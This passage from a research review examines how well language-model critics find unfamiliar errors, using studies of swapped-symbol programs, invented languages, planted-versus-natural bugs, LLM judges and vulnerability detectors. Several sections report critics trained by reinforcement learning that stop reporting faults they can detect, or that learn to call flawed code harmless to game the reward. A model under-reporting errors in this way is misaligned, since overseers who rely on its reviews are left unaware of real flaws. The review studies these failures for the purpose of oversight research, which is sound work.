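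Take a program in which they planted the line `a = (3045 / 0)`. Under the swapped rules the same fault reads `a = (3045 * 0)`, because * now means division. The text `3045 / 0` would be harmless, since / now means multiplication and the result is 0. A critic that goes by appearances will get both wrong:

| Text of the program | Meaning under the swapped rules | Critic that recognises | Critic that derives |
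|---|---|---|---|
| `3045 * 0` | Division by zero | Passes it | Flags it |
| `3045 / 0` | Multiplication, giving 0 | Flags it | Passes it |

PrEx plants only the fault in the upper row. The modulo sign and the keywords keep their usual meanings under the swap, so division by zero is the only one of the five errors that looks different in the code. It accounts for one program in six. A critic that always read * as multiplication but judged everything else perfectly would therefore score 83.3%.

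Marinov and colleagues tested nine openly available models from the Ministral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They ran most of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Random guessing scored between 16% and 18%. The three strongest models had the following accuracies, in per cent, with the K framework before the stroke and small-step rules after it:

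| Model | Programs | Ordinary rules | Swapped symbols | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Human-written | 99 / 98 | 77 / 71 | 98 / 88 |
| | Model-translated | 98 / 97 | 75 / 70 | 92 / 83 |
| | Fuzzer-generated | 89 / 90 | 58 / 57 | 68 / 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | Human-written | 99 / 99 | 79 / 78 | 91 / 89 |
| | Model-translated | 97 / 88 | 78 / 71 | 81 / 68 |
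| | Fuzzer-generated | 88 / 76 | 54 / 51 | 66 / 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | Human-written | 99 / 97 | 81 / 78 | 72 / 68 |
| | Model-translated | 95 / 95 | 75 / 77 | 52 / 49 |
| | Fuzzer-generated | 73 / 77 | 48 / 44 | 24 / 29 |

No model, including those not shown, scored above 81% with swapped symbols. On the short human-written programs, the best scores are just below the 83.3% that a critic would get if it failed to recognise the rewritten division. The totals alone can't prove that the models' errors were on the programs such a critic would get wrong. But Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and that the most common failure on these programs was to pass a faulty one. We would expect both results if the critics still read `3045 * 0` as multiplication.

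With invented symbols, the results varied much more between models. The median drop on human-written programs was 32 points, compared with 19 under the swap. Yet with K rules DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost only one point. It must have used the supplied definitions, because it couldn't have learned the new symbols' meanings from ordinary text. Written reasoning also helped a lot with invented symbols. With K rules and human-written programs, it raised Ministral 3 14B from 32% to 91% on invented symbols, but only from 75% to 79% on swapped ones. This is probably because a model has to look up a strange symbol but doesn't seem to need to look up a familiar one.

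Even so, success with invented symbols isn't quite derivation, because a model could translate them back into the usual ones and then recognise an ordinary division by zero. PrEx uses a familiar kind of error in every condition, and only its written form is new. Textbooks describe division by zero at length, which puts it no higher than level 3 on the scale of novelty, and the prompt included the rule that makes it an error. PrEx is therefore an easy test of derivation. A pass would have shown little about new kinds of error, but the failures under the swap do count against the claim that a critic will use a standard it has been given.

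Strict scoring makes some failures look worse than they were. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly reported a modulo by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Such mistakes were fairly rare on the human-written programs, where the three strongest models cited a wrong rule between 63 and 169 times in 5,832 answers.

Program length caused a separate problem, because a critic may know every rule and still lose track of a variable in 800 lines. Even under ordinary rules, where recognition and derivation give the same answer, all three models did worse on the long fuzzer-generated programs. Each also raised many false alarms on them, rejecting 341 to 453 of 984 valid programs (35% to 46%) across the six combinations of rules and styles.

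### Stronger models on the same language

PrEx included no closed models, but an earlier study by much the same group did. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same language and swaps. They asked eleven models to predict the final value of every variable in a program, which tests simulation rather than criticism. The task is also stricter than PrEx's, because a single lapse into the usual meaning of + can make the answer wrong.

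The swap hardly affected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on human-written programs. It scored 97% with K rules and 98% with small-step rules, compared with 100% and 99% with ordinary symbols. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from nearly perfect scores to 79% in both styles. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 93% to 21% in one style and from 95% to 3% in the other. Most models could match a rule to its plain English description almost without error, so trouble reading the notation does not explain the drops.

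So in short programs, at least one model could set aside the usual meanings of symbols when given new ones. On the fuzzer-generated programs, Gemini's score fell to 26% and 39%. It scored only 69% on those programs with ordinary symbols, so their length explains part of the failure, but swapping the symbols lowered the score much further.

Swapped symbols did more damage than invented ones in this study, but less in PrEx. The two findings are compatible because swapping operators affects almost every line of a simulation but changes the appearance of only one of the five errors in PrEx. Invented symbols also hide the loops and the `break` and `continue` statements that a PrEx critic has to find.

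### Languages nobody has spoken

Translating back is harder when the rules have no close counterpart. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the view that language models only recombine surface patterns of text. They described invented languages to models and asked the models to write in those languages, without giving any sample output. For each task, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, the open models OLMo-2 and Llama-3, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning.

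One task was to write a story using words built from letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as VF and PX. A model might produce these pairs just because they were in the prompt, so a control prompt listed the same pairs with instructions to write the story in ordinary English. GPT-4o's median share of rare pairs was 57% when it was told to use them and 0.2% with the control prompt. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed similar gaps. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference.

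In another task, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every clause and mark it with the ending -qw. They chose second verbs close in meaning to the first, with a median similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical). When the instructions explicitly required the two verbs to be unrelated, each model's median fell to between 0.17 and 0.34, although many outputs broke other parts of the rule.

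The hardest task was translating into a language written in digits, where 0 separates words, 3 is a pronoun, 7 is "father" and 8 is "cat". A 5 makes a word female, but after a verb it marks the past tense. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes `354075608095!-`, in which 354 is "her", 756 is "mother's", 8 is "cat" and 95! is "was happy". The prompt gave about 17 such instructions. Median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama.

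The team also checked whether these languages could have appeared in the models' training data. They searched eight large training corpora for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only a paraphrase of the rule about zero, a few times per corpus, and the examples they retrieved were about embroidery patterns and email links. They then tested whether word statistics from the corpora could predict the translations, and found almost no sign that they could. These checks are unusually thorough, but the developers of GPT-4o and Qwen do not publish their training data, so the search is indirect for those models. Zimmerman and colleagues also mention that during early trials ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks later.

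An idea can also appear in the training data even if a particular phrase for it does not. Tense endings and verb-final languages are standard material in linguistics, so the parts of these rules were not new, even where the combination was. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that models can apply only rules they have practised. It tested writing rather than critique, though, and a model that can mostly write by a rule may still fail to notice when someone else breaks it, just as skill at solving mathematical problems poorly predicted skill at finding a student's first wrong step.

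### Old rules in new combinations

A third line of work keeps the rules familiar but changes the problems. A finite automaton is a simple abstract machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Computer science students learn to build automata that accept exactly the strings that fit a given description.

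Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on automata problems in *Beyond Memorization*. All three models answered all 50 factual questions correctly. The researchers then gave them 90 construction problems that are publicly available with solutions, and 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, generated the other 120 from random machines, and checked textbooks, search results and online repositories for matches.

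| Model | Public problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89.5% | 59.1% |

Shelat and colleagues conclude too quickly that success on the public problems mostly reflects memorised patterns. The new problems are also harder, which could itself lower the models' scores. In the researchers' own example, all three models could build a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is "a". All three failed when the "a" had to be fourth-to-last instead and "bb" was forbidden anywhere before an "a". The researchers call the change of position minor, but the smallest complete machine has 8 states for the first problem and 17 for the second. A model that worked everything out from the rules, with a small chance of error at each state, would also do worse on the second.

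Prompting also made a difference. When the researchers told Gemini to explore four standard methods of construction, its score on the new problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0%. Memory of past solutions can't easily explain that gain, since the problems were the same.

The failures bear on critique in one respect. The models often tested their machines on strings the machines should accept but neglected strings they should reject. Checking work against a standard requires both, because an automaton that accepts everything would pass every test of the first kind.

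### Do the results conflict?

The two papers' claims are compatible, even though models "lean on priors" in one title and are "not stochastic parrots" in the other. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show that a model can sometimes follow a rule that conflicts with the patterns of ordinary text, which a few clear cases can establish. Marinov and colleagues ask whether models do so reliably, which would take many more cases to answer.

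The studies' results have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Each study found large differences between models given the same rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro coped with swapped operators in short programs where DeepSeek-Qwen 32B failed almost completely, and Qwen with reasoning came much closer than GPT-4o to the right translation into digits. Performance also falls as the work gets longer or the number of conditions grows, even when the rules are familiar. So a poor score may mean that the model relied on old patterns, or that it made a mistake while deriving the answer. The swapped symbols in PrEx separate the two, because a short program leaves little to lose track of. A model that still accepts `3045 * 0` in such a program is probably reading * in the usual way.

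Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, though there is some evidence that the difficulty remains. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. Those two did best, but all six were far from perfect. Such questions are much looser than the rules of a programming language, so the result is only weak evidence of how the same models would do on PrEx.

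If the pattern in PrEx holds more widely, critics are most likely to miss errors where a rule looks familiar but differs in one respect, as when a company's software uses a common function name for something unusual. The faulty work then looks like sound work, and a critic that judges by that likeness will accept it. A critic faced with a wholly unfamiliar notation is less at risk because it has good reason to consult the rules.

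None of these studies tests a critic at level 4. PrEx tests whether a model can find errors, but only of familiar kinds, and the studies with invented languages introduce new rules without giving the model any errors to find. A better test would add to C* a rule with no familiar counterpart, such as a ban on assigning to the same variable on two consecutive lines, and have the critic look for planted violations. The critic would also review the same programs without the rule, when they contain no errors. A critic that flagged them only when the rule was in force could not be relying on how they look.

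## Critics trained on planted errors and tested on natural ones

A critic may miss an error of a new kind for reasons other than its newness. To judge whether newness is the reason, we need to know how often critics miss errors of familiar kinds. Much of the evidence on this comes from critics trained on planted errors and tested on natural ones. This is level 2 on the scale of novelty, where the kind of error is familiar but its source is new.

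### Why developers plant errors

Natural errors are scarce. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, searched the change histories of more than 3,000 Python projects for places where a programmer had used the wrong variable and later fixed it, and found 1,309. They produced 147,409 such bugs for training alone by swapping variables in correct code.

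People also find it hard to label natural errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the CriticGPT paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors rank critiques of code written by ChatGPT. The contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Without that description, a contractor who has overlooked a bug can't mark a critique down for missing it.

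Software testing has an older argument for planting errors. In 1978 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed judging a set of tests by making small changes to a program and checking whether any test fails. They argued that tests that catch all the simple faults will tend to catch complex ones too, and called this the coupling effect. Suppose a program should admit anyone aged 18 or over, and someone changes "at least 18" to "over 18". Only a test with the age 18 reveals the change. That test will also catch a more complicated fault elsewhere in the program, such as a miscalculated birthday, if the fault changes the result for an 18-year-old.

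This argument only partly applies to critics. A test runs the program and compares the result with the correct one, so what the fault looks like doesn't matter. A critic that reads code may instead learn what planted faults look like. The coupling effect gives more reason for hope about a critic that must produce an input that makes the program fail, as in *Honesty Is a Race*.

### Early bug detectors

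The detectors that He and colleagues examined were much smaller than today's language models, and each targeted one narrow kind of bug. They scored above 90% on planted bugs, but earlier studies had found that fewer than 10% of the detectors' warnings on real projects were correct.

To find out why, He and colleagues changed the test in stages. They trained a detector on planted variable misuses, and it was close to perfect on other planted ones. When they replaced the planted misuses in the test with natural ones, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. They then added a realistic amount of correct code, and precision dropped to 3%. Precision usually falls when errors are rare. The loss of recall matters more here, because the kind of bug had not changed. Presumably a program that picks a wrong variable at random often picks an implausible one, while a programmer mixes up two that are easily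 confused.

Their remedy was to train in two phases, first on planted bugs in equal numbers with correct code, then on a few hundred natural bugs among a great deal of correct code. As a control, they also tried a second phase with the same balance but planted bugs. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they reported on natural bugs:

| Second phase of training | Variable misuse: bugs found, of 336 | False alarms | Wrong operator: bugs found, of 491 | False alarms |
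|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Planted bugs, mostly correct code | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Natural bugs, mostly correct code | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

Training on mostly correct code made the detector flag code far less often, whether the bugs in the training data were planted or natural. Using natural bugs made a further difference, which was large for wrong operators, where the detector found 216 bugs instead of 29. For variable misuse, the full method still missed 290 of the 336 bugs and found fewer than the detector trained without the second phase. But its warnings had become worth reading. When He and colleagues checked 100 of its variable-misuse warnings on current projects, 50 were bugs and 10 were lesser faults.

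### CriticGPT

CriticGPT, a much more capable critic from the GPT-4 family, reviewed short pieces of Python. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI also asked them to run an existing critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of that code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the second model rated highly.

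McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on two sets of bugs. Contractors had inserted the first set on purpose. The second set contained natural bugs that contractors had noticed in ChatGPT's unaltered answers during ordinary rating work. These were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to catch, as expected, since a person had already caught each one.

On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, although the human reviewers had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each. On the natural bugs, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. The human critiques were better on natural bugs than on inserted ones, so the lower figure doesn't show that CriticGPT was worse at natural bugs.

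In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report that a critic trained by reinforcement learning alone had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. They say it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. The critic and ChatGPT started from the same base model, so the critic may well have been able to find those errors but stopped reporting them. A search procedure that made it comment on more passages produced more complete critiques on both sets of bugs, which fits that explanation. Training on planted errors can therefore make a critic worse at reporting kinds of error that were rarely planted, even when the underlying model can detect them.

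The results still favor training on planted errors. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on the natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. In an automated evaluation, a critic trained only on unaltered answers did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors' disagreements about unaltered code made the training signal too noisy.

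The critics also did more than detect signs of tampering. The team trained separate classifiers to tell whether a person had altered the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

Two further tests differed from the training data in different ways. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor checked the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave such low ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the reviewers could read its arguments. Still, the result suggests that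 training on code carried over to other subjects.

The second test also used code, but with harder natural errors. The team sampled many ChatGPT solutions to competition problems until they had pairs, one passing and one failing, that people found hard to tell apart. An early critic did not significantly help people choose between them.

These results are weak evidence about new kinds of error. Nobody sorted the problems in the answers rated flawless by kind, and a GPT-4 model's training data surely covered most of those kinds, so the test certainly reaches level 2 and perhaps level 3. The mistakes in the competition programs could have been ordinary ones that were hard to see.

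### Two critics of table reading

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* offers a more direct comparison, since the researchers trained two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model as critics, one on natural errors and the other on planted ones. Critic-4B learned from passages in which Qwen3-8B had answered questions about tables, and which the stronger Claude Sonnet 3.7 had labeled. For Critic-4B-Synthetic, a program planted errors by swapping a value for one in a different row or column, deleting the row that an answer relied on, or dropping a row from an answer that listed every row.

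The test set contained 3,600 passages written by three models on three sets of questions, and half of the passages had natural errors. Critic-4B reached an F1 of 78.2%, compared with 69.5% for the untrained model and 66.7% for flagging every passage. It did better than the untrained model on every combination of writing model and question set, though it had trained on only one combination.

Critic-4B-Synthetic improved when either the model or the question set matched its training data. Its performance declined on financial tables and on the answers of Llama 4 Scout, a model that does not reason at length before answering. The researchers suggest that it had overfitted to biases in the planted data. One such bias comes from their method, which kept a planted error only if it changed the answer when Qwen3-8B tried the question again. Natural misreadings are often harmless. Among Qwen3-8B's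 responses with a misreading, 47% still reached the right answer on the training questions and 57% did on the financial tables. A critic trained on errors that changed the answer could easily learn to accept harmless ones.

The planted and natural errors were both misquoted or missing table entries, so a new kind of error can't explain the decline. The comparison was slightly uneven because Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled both Critic-4B's training data and the test set, though it had the correct answers only for the test set. Some of Critic-4B's advantage may therefore come from having learned that model's tendencies.

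Critics trained on planted errors sometimes do better in such comparisons. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes critics that check the actions of models operating a computer through its screen. The researchers trained one critic on 50,000 planted wrong actions and another on 50,000 that a GPT model had labelled as wrong, adding the same number of correct actions to each. The critic trained on planted errors clearly did better. As with CriticGPT, reliable labels may have mattered more than realistic errors.

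### The same mistakes, planted and natural

If planted errors fail to prepare critics because they are unrealistic, more realistic ones should solve the problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice errors in step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, a program replaced between one and four correct steps with wrong ones. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models were trained to write the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

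The team designed the planted multiplication errors after studying errors that models actually make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check that the planted errors resembled natural ones, they took 100 natural errors and generated 10,000 planted versions of each step that had gone wrong. For the three models, between 95% and 99% of the natural errors matched a planted one digit for digit.

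The trained models nevertheless flagged far fewer natural errors than planted ones. The natural errors each model was tested on came from a version of that model trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 flagged 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones.

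The multiplication results are likely due to the two sorts of error occurring in different places. A program plants errors at random, mostly in steps the model can do. Natural errors occur in steps that are hard for the model, so a model that redoes such a step will often get the same wrong answer and miss the error. In support of this, when the models noticed an error but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated the original wrong step.

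It can't be the whole explanation, because checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, and models missed natural errors there too. Wu and colleagues measured how similar planted and natural errors were only for multiplication, so the planted Sudoku errors may have been less realistic. The models were also tiny, and the tasks were toy problems. But the multiplication result shows that a critic can train on errors of exactly the right form and still miss them when they occur naturally.

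### Judges and the next generation of models

Even when nobody plants errors, their source can change, because developers release new models every few months and a critic trained on one generation's mistakes soon has to review the next generation's. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this change in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They studied judges, which are models that read two answers to a question and choose the better one. Both answers came from the same model, and exactly one was correct. A judge scored only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

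The older models in the study solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. For one judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, the scores on questions it had not seen in training were:

| Training | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
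| On older models' answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| On newer models' answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |

The fall from 58.5% to 55.3% may only mean that the newer answers are harder to judge, since the untrained judge fell by almost as much. Singh and colleagues treat it as a failure to generalise. The last column is better evidence that training data matter, because the answers are the same and only the training differs. Fresh data added four points there. Retraining helped every judge tested, though the gains were somewhat smaller on a second set of questions, which tested knowledge more than reasoning.

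New questions lowered the judge's score more than new models did. The judge trained on older models scored 63.4% on new answers to questions from its training set, about five points more than on unseen questions from the same collection. This loss is at level 1, because neither the subject nor the models that wrote the answers changed. The newer models may also have made different kinds of mistakes, but nobody sorted the mistakes by kind, so the study can't separate the effect of a new kind of mistake from the effect of a new source.

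### Separating a new kind from a new source

Most of these experiments measure transfer at levels 1 and 2. Critics often fail even at those levels, so a poor result on a new kind of error is hard to interpret. Nearly all of Gemma 3's natural slips in multiplication exactly matched planted ones. If they had been of a kind left out of its training, the fall from 83% to 20% would have looked like strong evidence that critics cannot find new kinds of error.

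An experimenter can separate the effect of a new kind of error from the effect of switching from planted to natural errors by testing a critic on natural errors of both familiar and held-out kinds. Suppose a critic finds 90% of planted errors of familiar kinds but only 25% of natural errors of a held-out kind. If it finds 30% of natural errors of familiar kinds, the newness of the held-out kind explains at most about 5 points of the 65-point gap, provided the two sets of natural errors are equally hard. If it finds 85% of them, newness is probably the main cause. Experiments that leave whole categories of software bug out of training need the same comparison, as do tests that plant errors in scientific papers.

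## Software bugs from categories left out of training

Experimenters can use the numbered types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) to choose which kinds of error to leave out of a critic's training. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a user as a command, and CWE-416 is use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back. A second list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual flaws in particular products. CVE entries usually carry CWE labels, so researchers can sort thousands of naturally occurring errors by type without making up their own categories.

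Recent language models have almost certainly trained on text from the CWE catalogue, so these tests can reach level 3 on the novelty scale but not level 4.

### What remains when a type is gone

Many CWE types are closely related. CWE-125 (reading outside the proper area of memory) and CWE-787 (writing outside it) both fall under the broader CWE-119. A critic trained on CWE-125 can already work out how long a stretch of memory is and whether a position falls beyond its end, which is most of what it needs for CWE-787. *RESCUE* (2025) describes a system that helps models write secure code by looking up known flaws, and that improved results by 3.9 points on average even for types missing from its collection. The paper attributes this partly to patterns that different types often share, as the variants of buffer overflow do. Leaving out a whole branch of the catalogue would therefore be a stricter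 test than leaving out single types.

The types also differ in what a critic must do to find them. *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent* (2026) contrasts hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), where a password is visible in the code, with improper access control (CWE-284), where the critic has to relate a request for data to the check on who may see it. A critic might find hard-coded credentials well without any training on them, but still do badly on improper access control after a lot of training.

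Recall alone can overstate how well a critic transfers to a new category of bug. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, without any training for the task, on 2,740 test cases. The model caught nearly all the SQL injections, but it also flagged 99.1% of the sound programs in that category. An experiment that held out SQL injection and reported only recall would have made the model seem to generalise almost perfectly. For insecure cookies, the model found only 8.3% of the flaws and raised no false alarms.

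### VulnLLM-R

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find vulnerabilities and held out some CWE types for testing. They used two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, as teachers. Each teacher analysed every training example eight times, and the team kept the shortest reasoning that ended in the right answer. Where every attempt failed, the team wrote hints for that type of flaw, such as a reminder to check that a program validates a divisor before dividing, and asked the teachers again. The 73 hints covered 19 types and produced about 30% more usable examples. The team then removed the hints and fine-tuned the small model on the teachers' reasoning, first in full and then in summary.

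Training on single functions covered 18 types in Python and 31 in C and C++. The tests covered 24 and 45, so 6 and 14 types were new to the fine-tuned model. The team also tested it on Java, a language left out of this training. For comparison, they trained one version on the correct answers with no reasoning, and another on the teachers' raw reasoning, including reasoning that had reached wrong answers. The F1 scores were:

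| Training | Python, all types | Python, held-out types | C, all types | C, held-out types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Answers only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Raw reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

The full method's performance barely fell on held-out bug types in Python and rose in C. The version trained on answers alone did better than the full method across all types but much worse on the held-out ones, falling by 38% in Python and 13% in C. We would expect this pattern if answers alone taught the model to recognise familiar flaws and reasoning taught it to work through the code. But the version trained on raw reasoning also fell sharply, so reasoning is not enough by itself.

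The Python score is uncertain because the test had only 142 functions. If the types were equally common, about 36 concerned the held-out types, so a handful of different verdicts would change the score noticeably. The gain in C probably means that the held-out types were easier, because unfamiliarity is unlikely to help. Elsewhere in the paper, perhaps on a different selection of programs, the same model gets 0.601 on C and C++, which differs from its C score here by much more than the gain. A better comparison would be with a copy of the model also trained on the held-out types. If the copy did no better on them, training on a type would have made little difference.

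The Java result mainly concerns a new language. All the Java programs came from Juliet, a collection of artificial examples that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built for testing bug-finding tools. The C and C++ half of Juliet was in the training data. Nie and colleagues removed comments and telltale names, but the flaws in the two halves may still follow similar patterns.

A list of possible faults can help a model a lot, as it did for the critics in the GRACE study, and some versions of the test prompt used by Nie and colleagues may have included one. The prompt they print contains the code and some instructions, but no candidate types. However, its instructions cover the case where the code has no flaw "related to the given CWE", and in a printed example from the version that searches whole projects, the model concludes that "none of the listed CWEs apply". The model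 also made its own shortlist at test time, by answering four times and then choosing among the types it had named. This shortlist gave it no outside hints.

The fine-tuned model may have learned more about the held-out types from the teachers' reasoning. In the same printed example, the model checks for a null pointer, then a buffer overflow, then a use after free, and rules out each one. If the teachers reasoned like this during training, they may have discussed held-out types while ruling them out. The fine-tuned model would then have practised checking for those types without seeing a labelled example of one. The version trained on answers alone would have had no such practice, which could explain part of its larger drop. Nie and colleagues don't name the held-out types, so outsiders can't easily search the training text for them.

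### Had the model already read about them?

The most obvious objection is that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and both teachers already covered all these bug types. Nie and colleagues reply that their base model performs poorly, which they take as evidence that the ability came from their own training rather than from pretraining.

This reply fails because a model can know something and not use it when asked. The base model may have known what a use-after-free is but not checked a function line by line for one. Training on other types could have taught it to do that, making its knowledge of the held-out types useful. The scoring also suggests this. Nie and colleagues compared models on whether they identified the correct CWE number. If the prompt listed no types, a correct answer on a held-out type required a number that had never been the right answer in fine-tuning. The model must have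 learned that number from pretraining or from a passing mention by a teacher.

Nie and colleagues suspected that larger models also used prior knowledge. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found flaws in the web server Nginx that depended on code missing from the prompt, apparently by using information from outside the prompt about how Nginx processes requests.

VulnLLM-R is fairly good evidence that a critic can find types of error it has not practised on, if it learns to reason about code and has read about those types. It offers little evidence about types that nobody has described.

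The team also tried further training with reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward when the model got both the verdict and the CWE number right. The model began to miss many more flaws. The team suspects it learned to call code harmless because naming the right type of flaw was much harder. This reward gives a critic an incentive not to report faults it can't name, including faults of a new kind.

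### Signals that the model's answer leaves out

More direct evidence that models can have information they don't report comes from Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. As a language model reads a piece of code, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from these numbers. If h is the list of activations from one layer, combined across the whole function, the probe computes

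score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself doesn't change.

Wiryadi trained a probe for each of five open models on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and the other fixed. The training pairs covered four types of vulnerability: path traversal (a user reaching files outside the permitted folder) and injection of operating-system commands, web scripts and database commands. The test used real disclosed vulnerabilities. A probe was correct on a pair if it scored the vulnerable function higher than the fixed one, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

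There were 234 vulnerabilities with none of the four training labels and 169 with at least one. To compare with the models' own answers, Wiryadi used the 147 unseen vulnerabilities whose fixes changed a single function. Wiryadi asked the models whether each function was vulnerable and compared the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no". The last column below gives each model's best result from three prompt styles. All figures are percentages of pairs.

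| Model | Probe, seen types | Probe, unseen types | Probe, unseen types, one function | Model's answer, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 56.2 |

The probes were correct on 64–80% of pairs with bug types seen in training and 62–69% of pairs with unseen types. Accuracy on unseen types was about ten points lower for the two Qwen models, and less than three points lower or no lower for the other three. So most of what the probes detected was not specific to the four training types, though they didn't detect much.

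In 72–97% of pairs, the model wrote the same verdict for the vulnerable function and its fix. The probabilities behind the verdicts did differ between the two functions, but the fix often got the higher probability of being vulnerable. Every probe did better than its model's best prompt, although the difference was statistically clear only for DeepSeek-Coder.

This weakens the reply about VulnLLM-R's base model, which belongs to the same family as two of the models here. A model may have relevant information about a type of flaw even if it answers questions about that flaw poorly.

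However, the probes may have relied on something simpler than the flaw. Security fixes often add a check, whatever the type of flaw, so a probe that learned to give lower scores to functions with more checks would beat chance on unseen types without representing why the code was unsafe. Nie and colleagues had a similar problem when they used only patched functions as harmless examples. Their model easily learned shortcuts, because the patched code often differed from the vulnerable code by a single added line. The four training types are also closely related, since each involves a program failing to check its input. And Wiryadi counted a type as unseen if its number was different, so a flaw labelled only CWE-77 (command injection in general) would count as unseen even though CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) was in training.

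The method is also limited in practice because it ranks a function against its own fix, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have. In preliminary runs, it performed at chance on types of flaw found mainly in C and C++, and Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the type of flaw or the amount of data was responsible.

### New data and rare types

Less favourable results come from studies that changed the data without deliberately changing the kinds of error. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, trained small models on existing collections of vulnerabilities. They compared each model's accuracy on unused examples from the same collection with its accuracy on BenchVul, a new test with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixes for each of 25 important CWE types. Guessing would score 0.5 on BenchVul. A model called UniXcoder had these results:

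| Training collection | Same collection | BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 |

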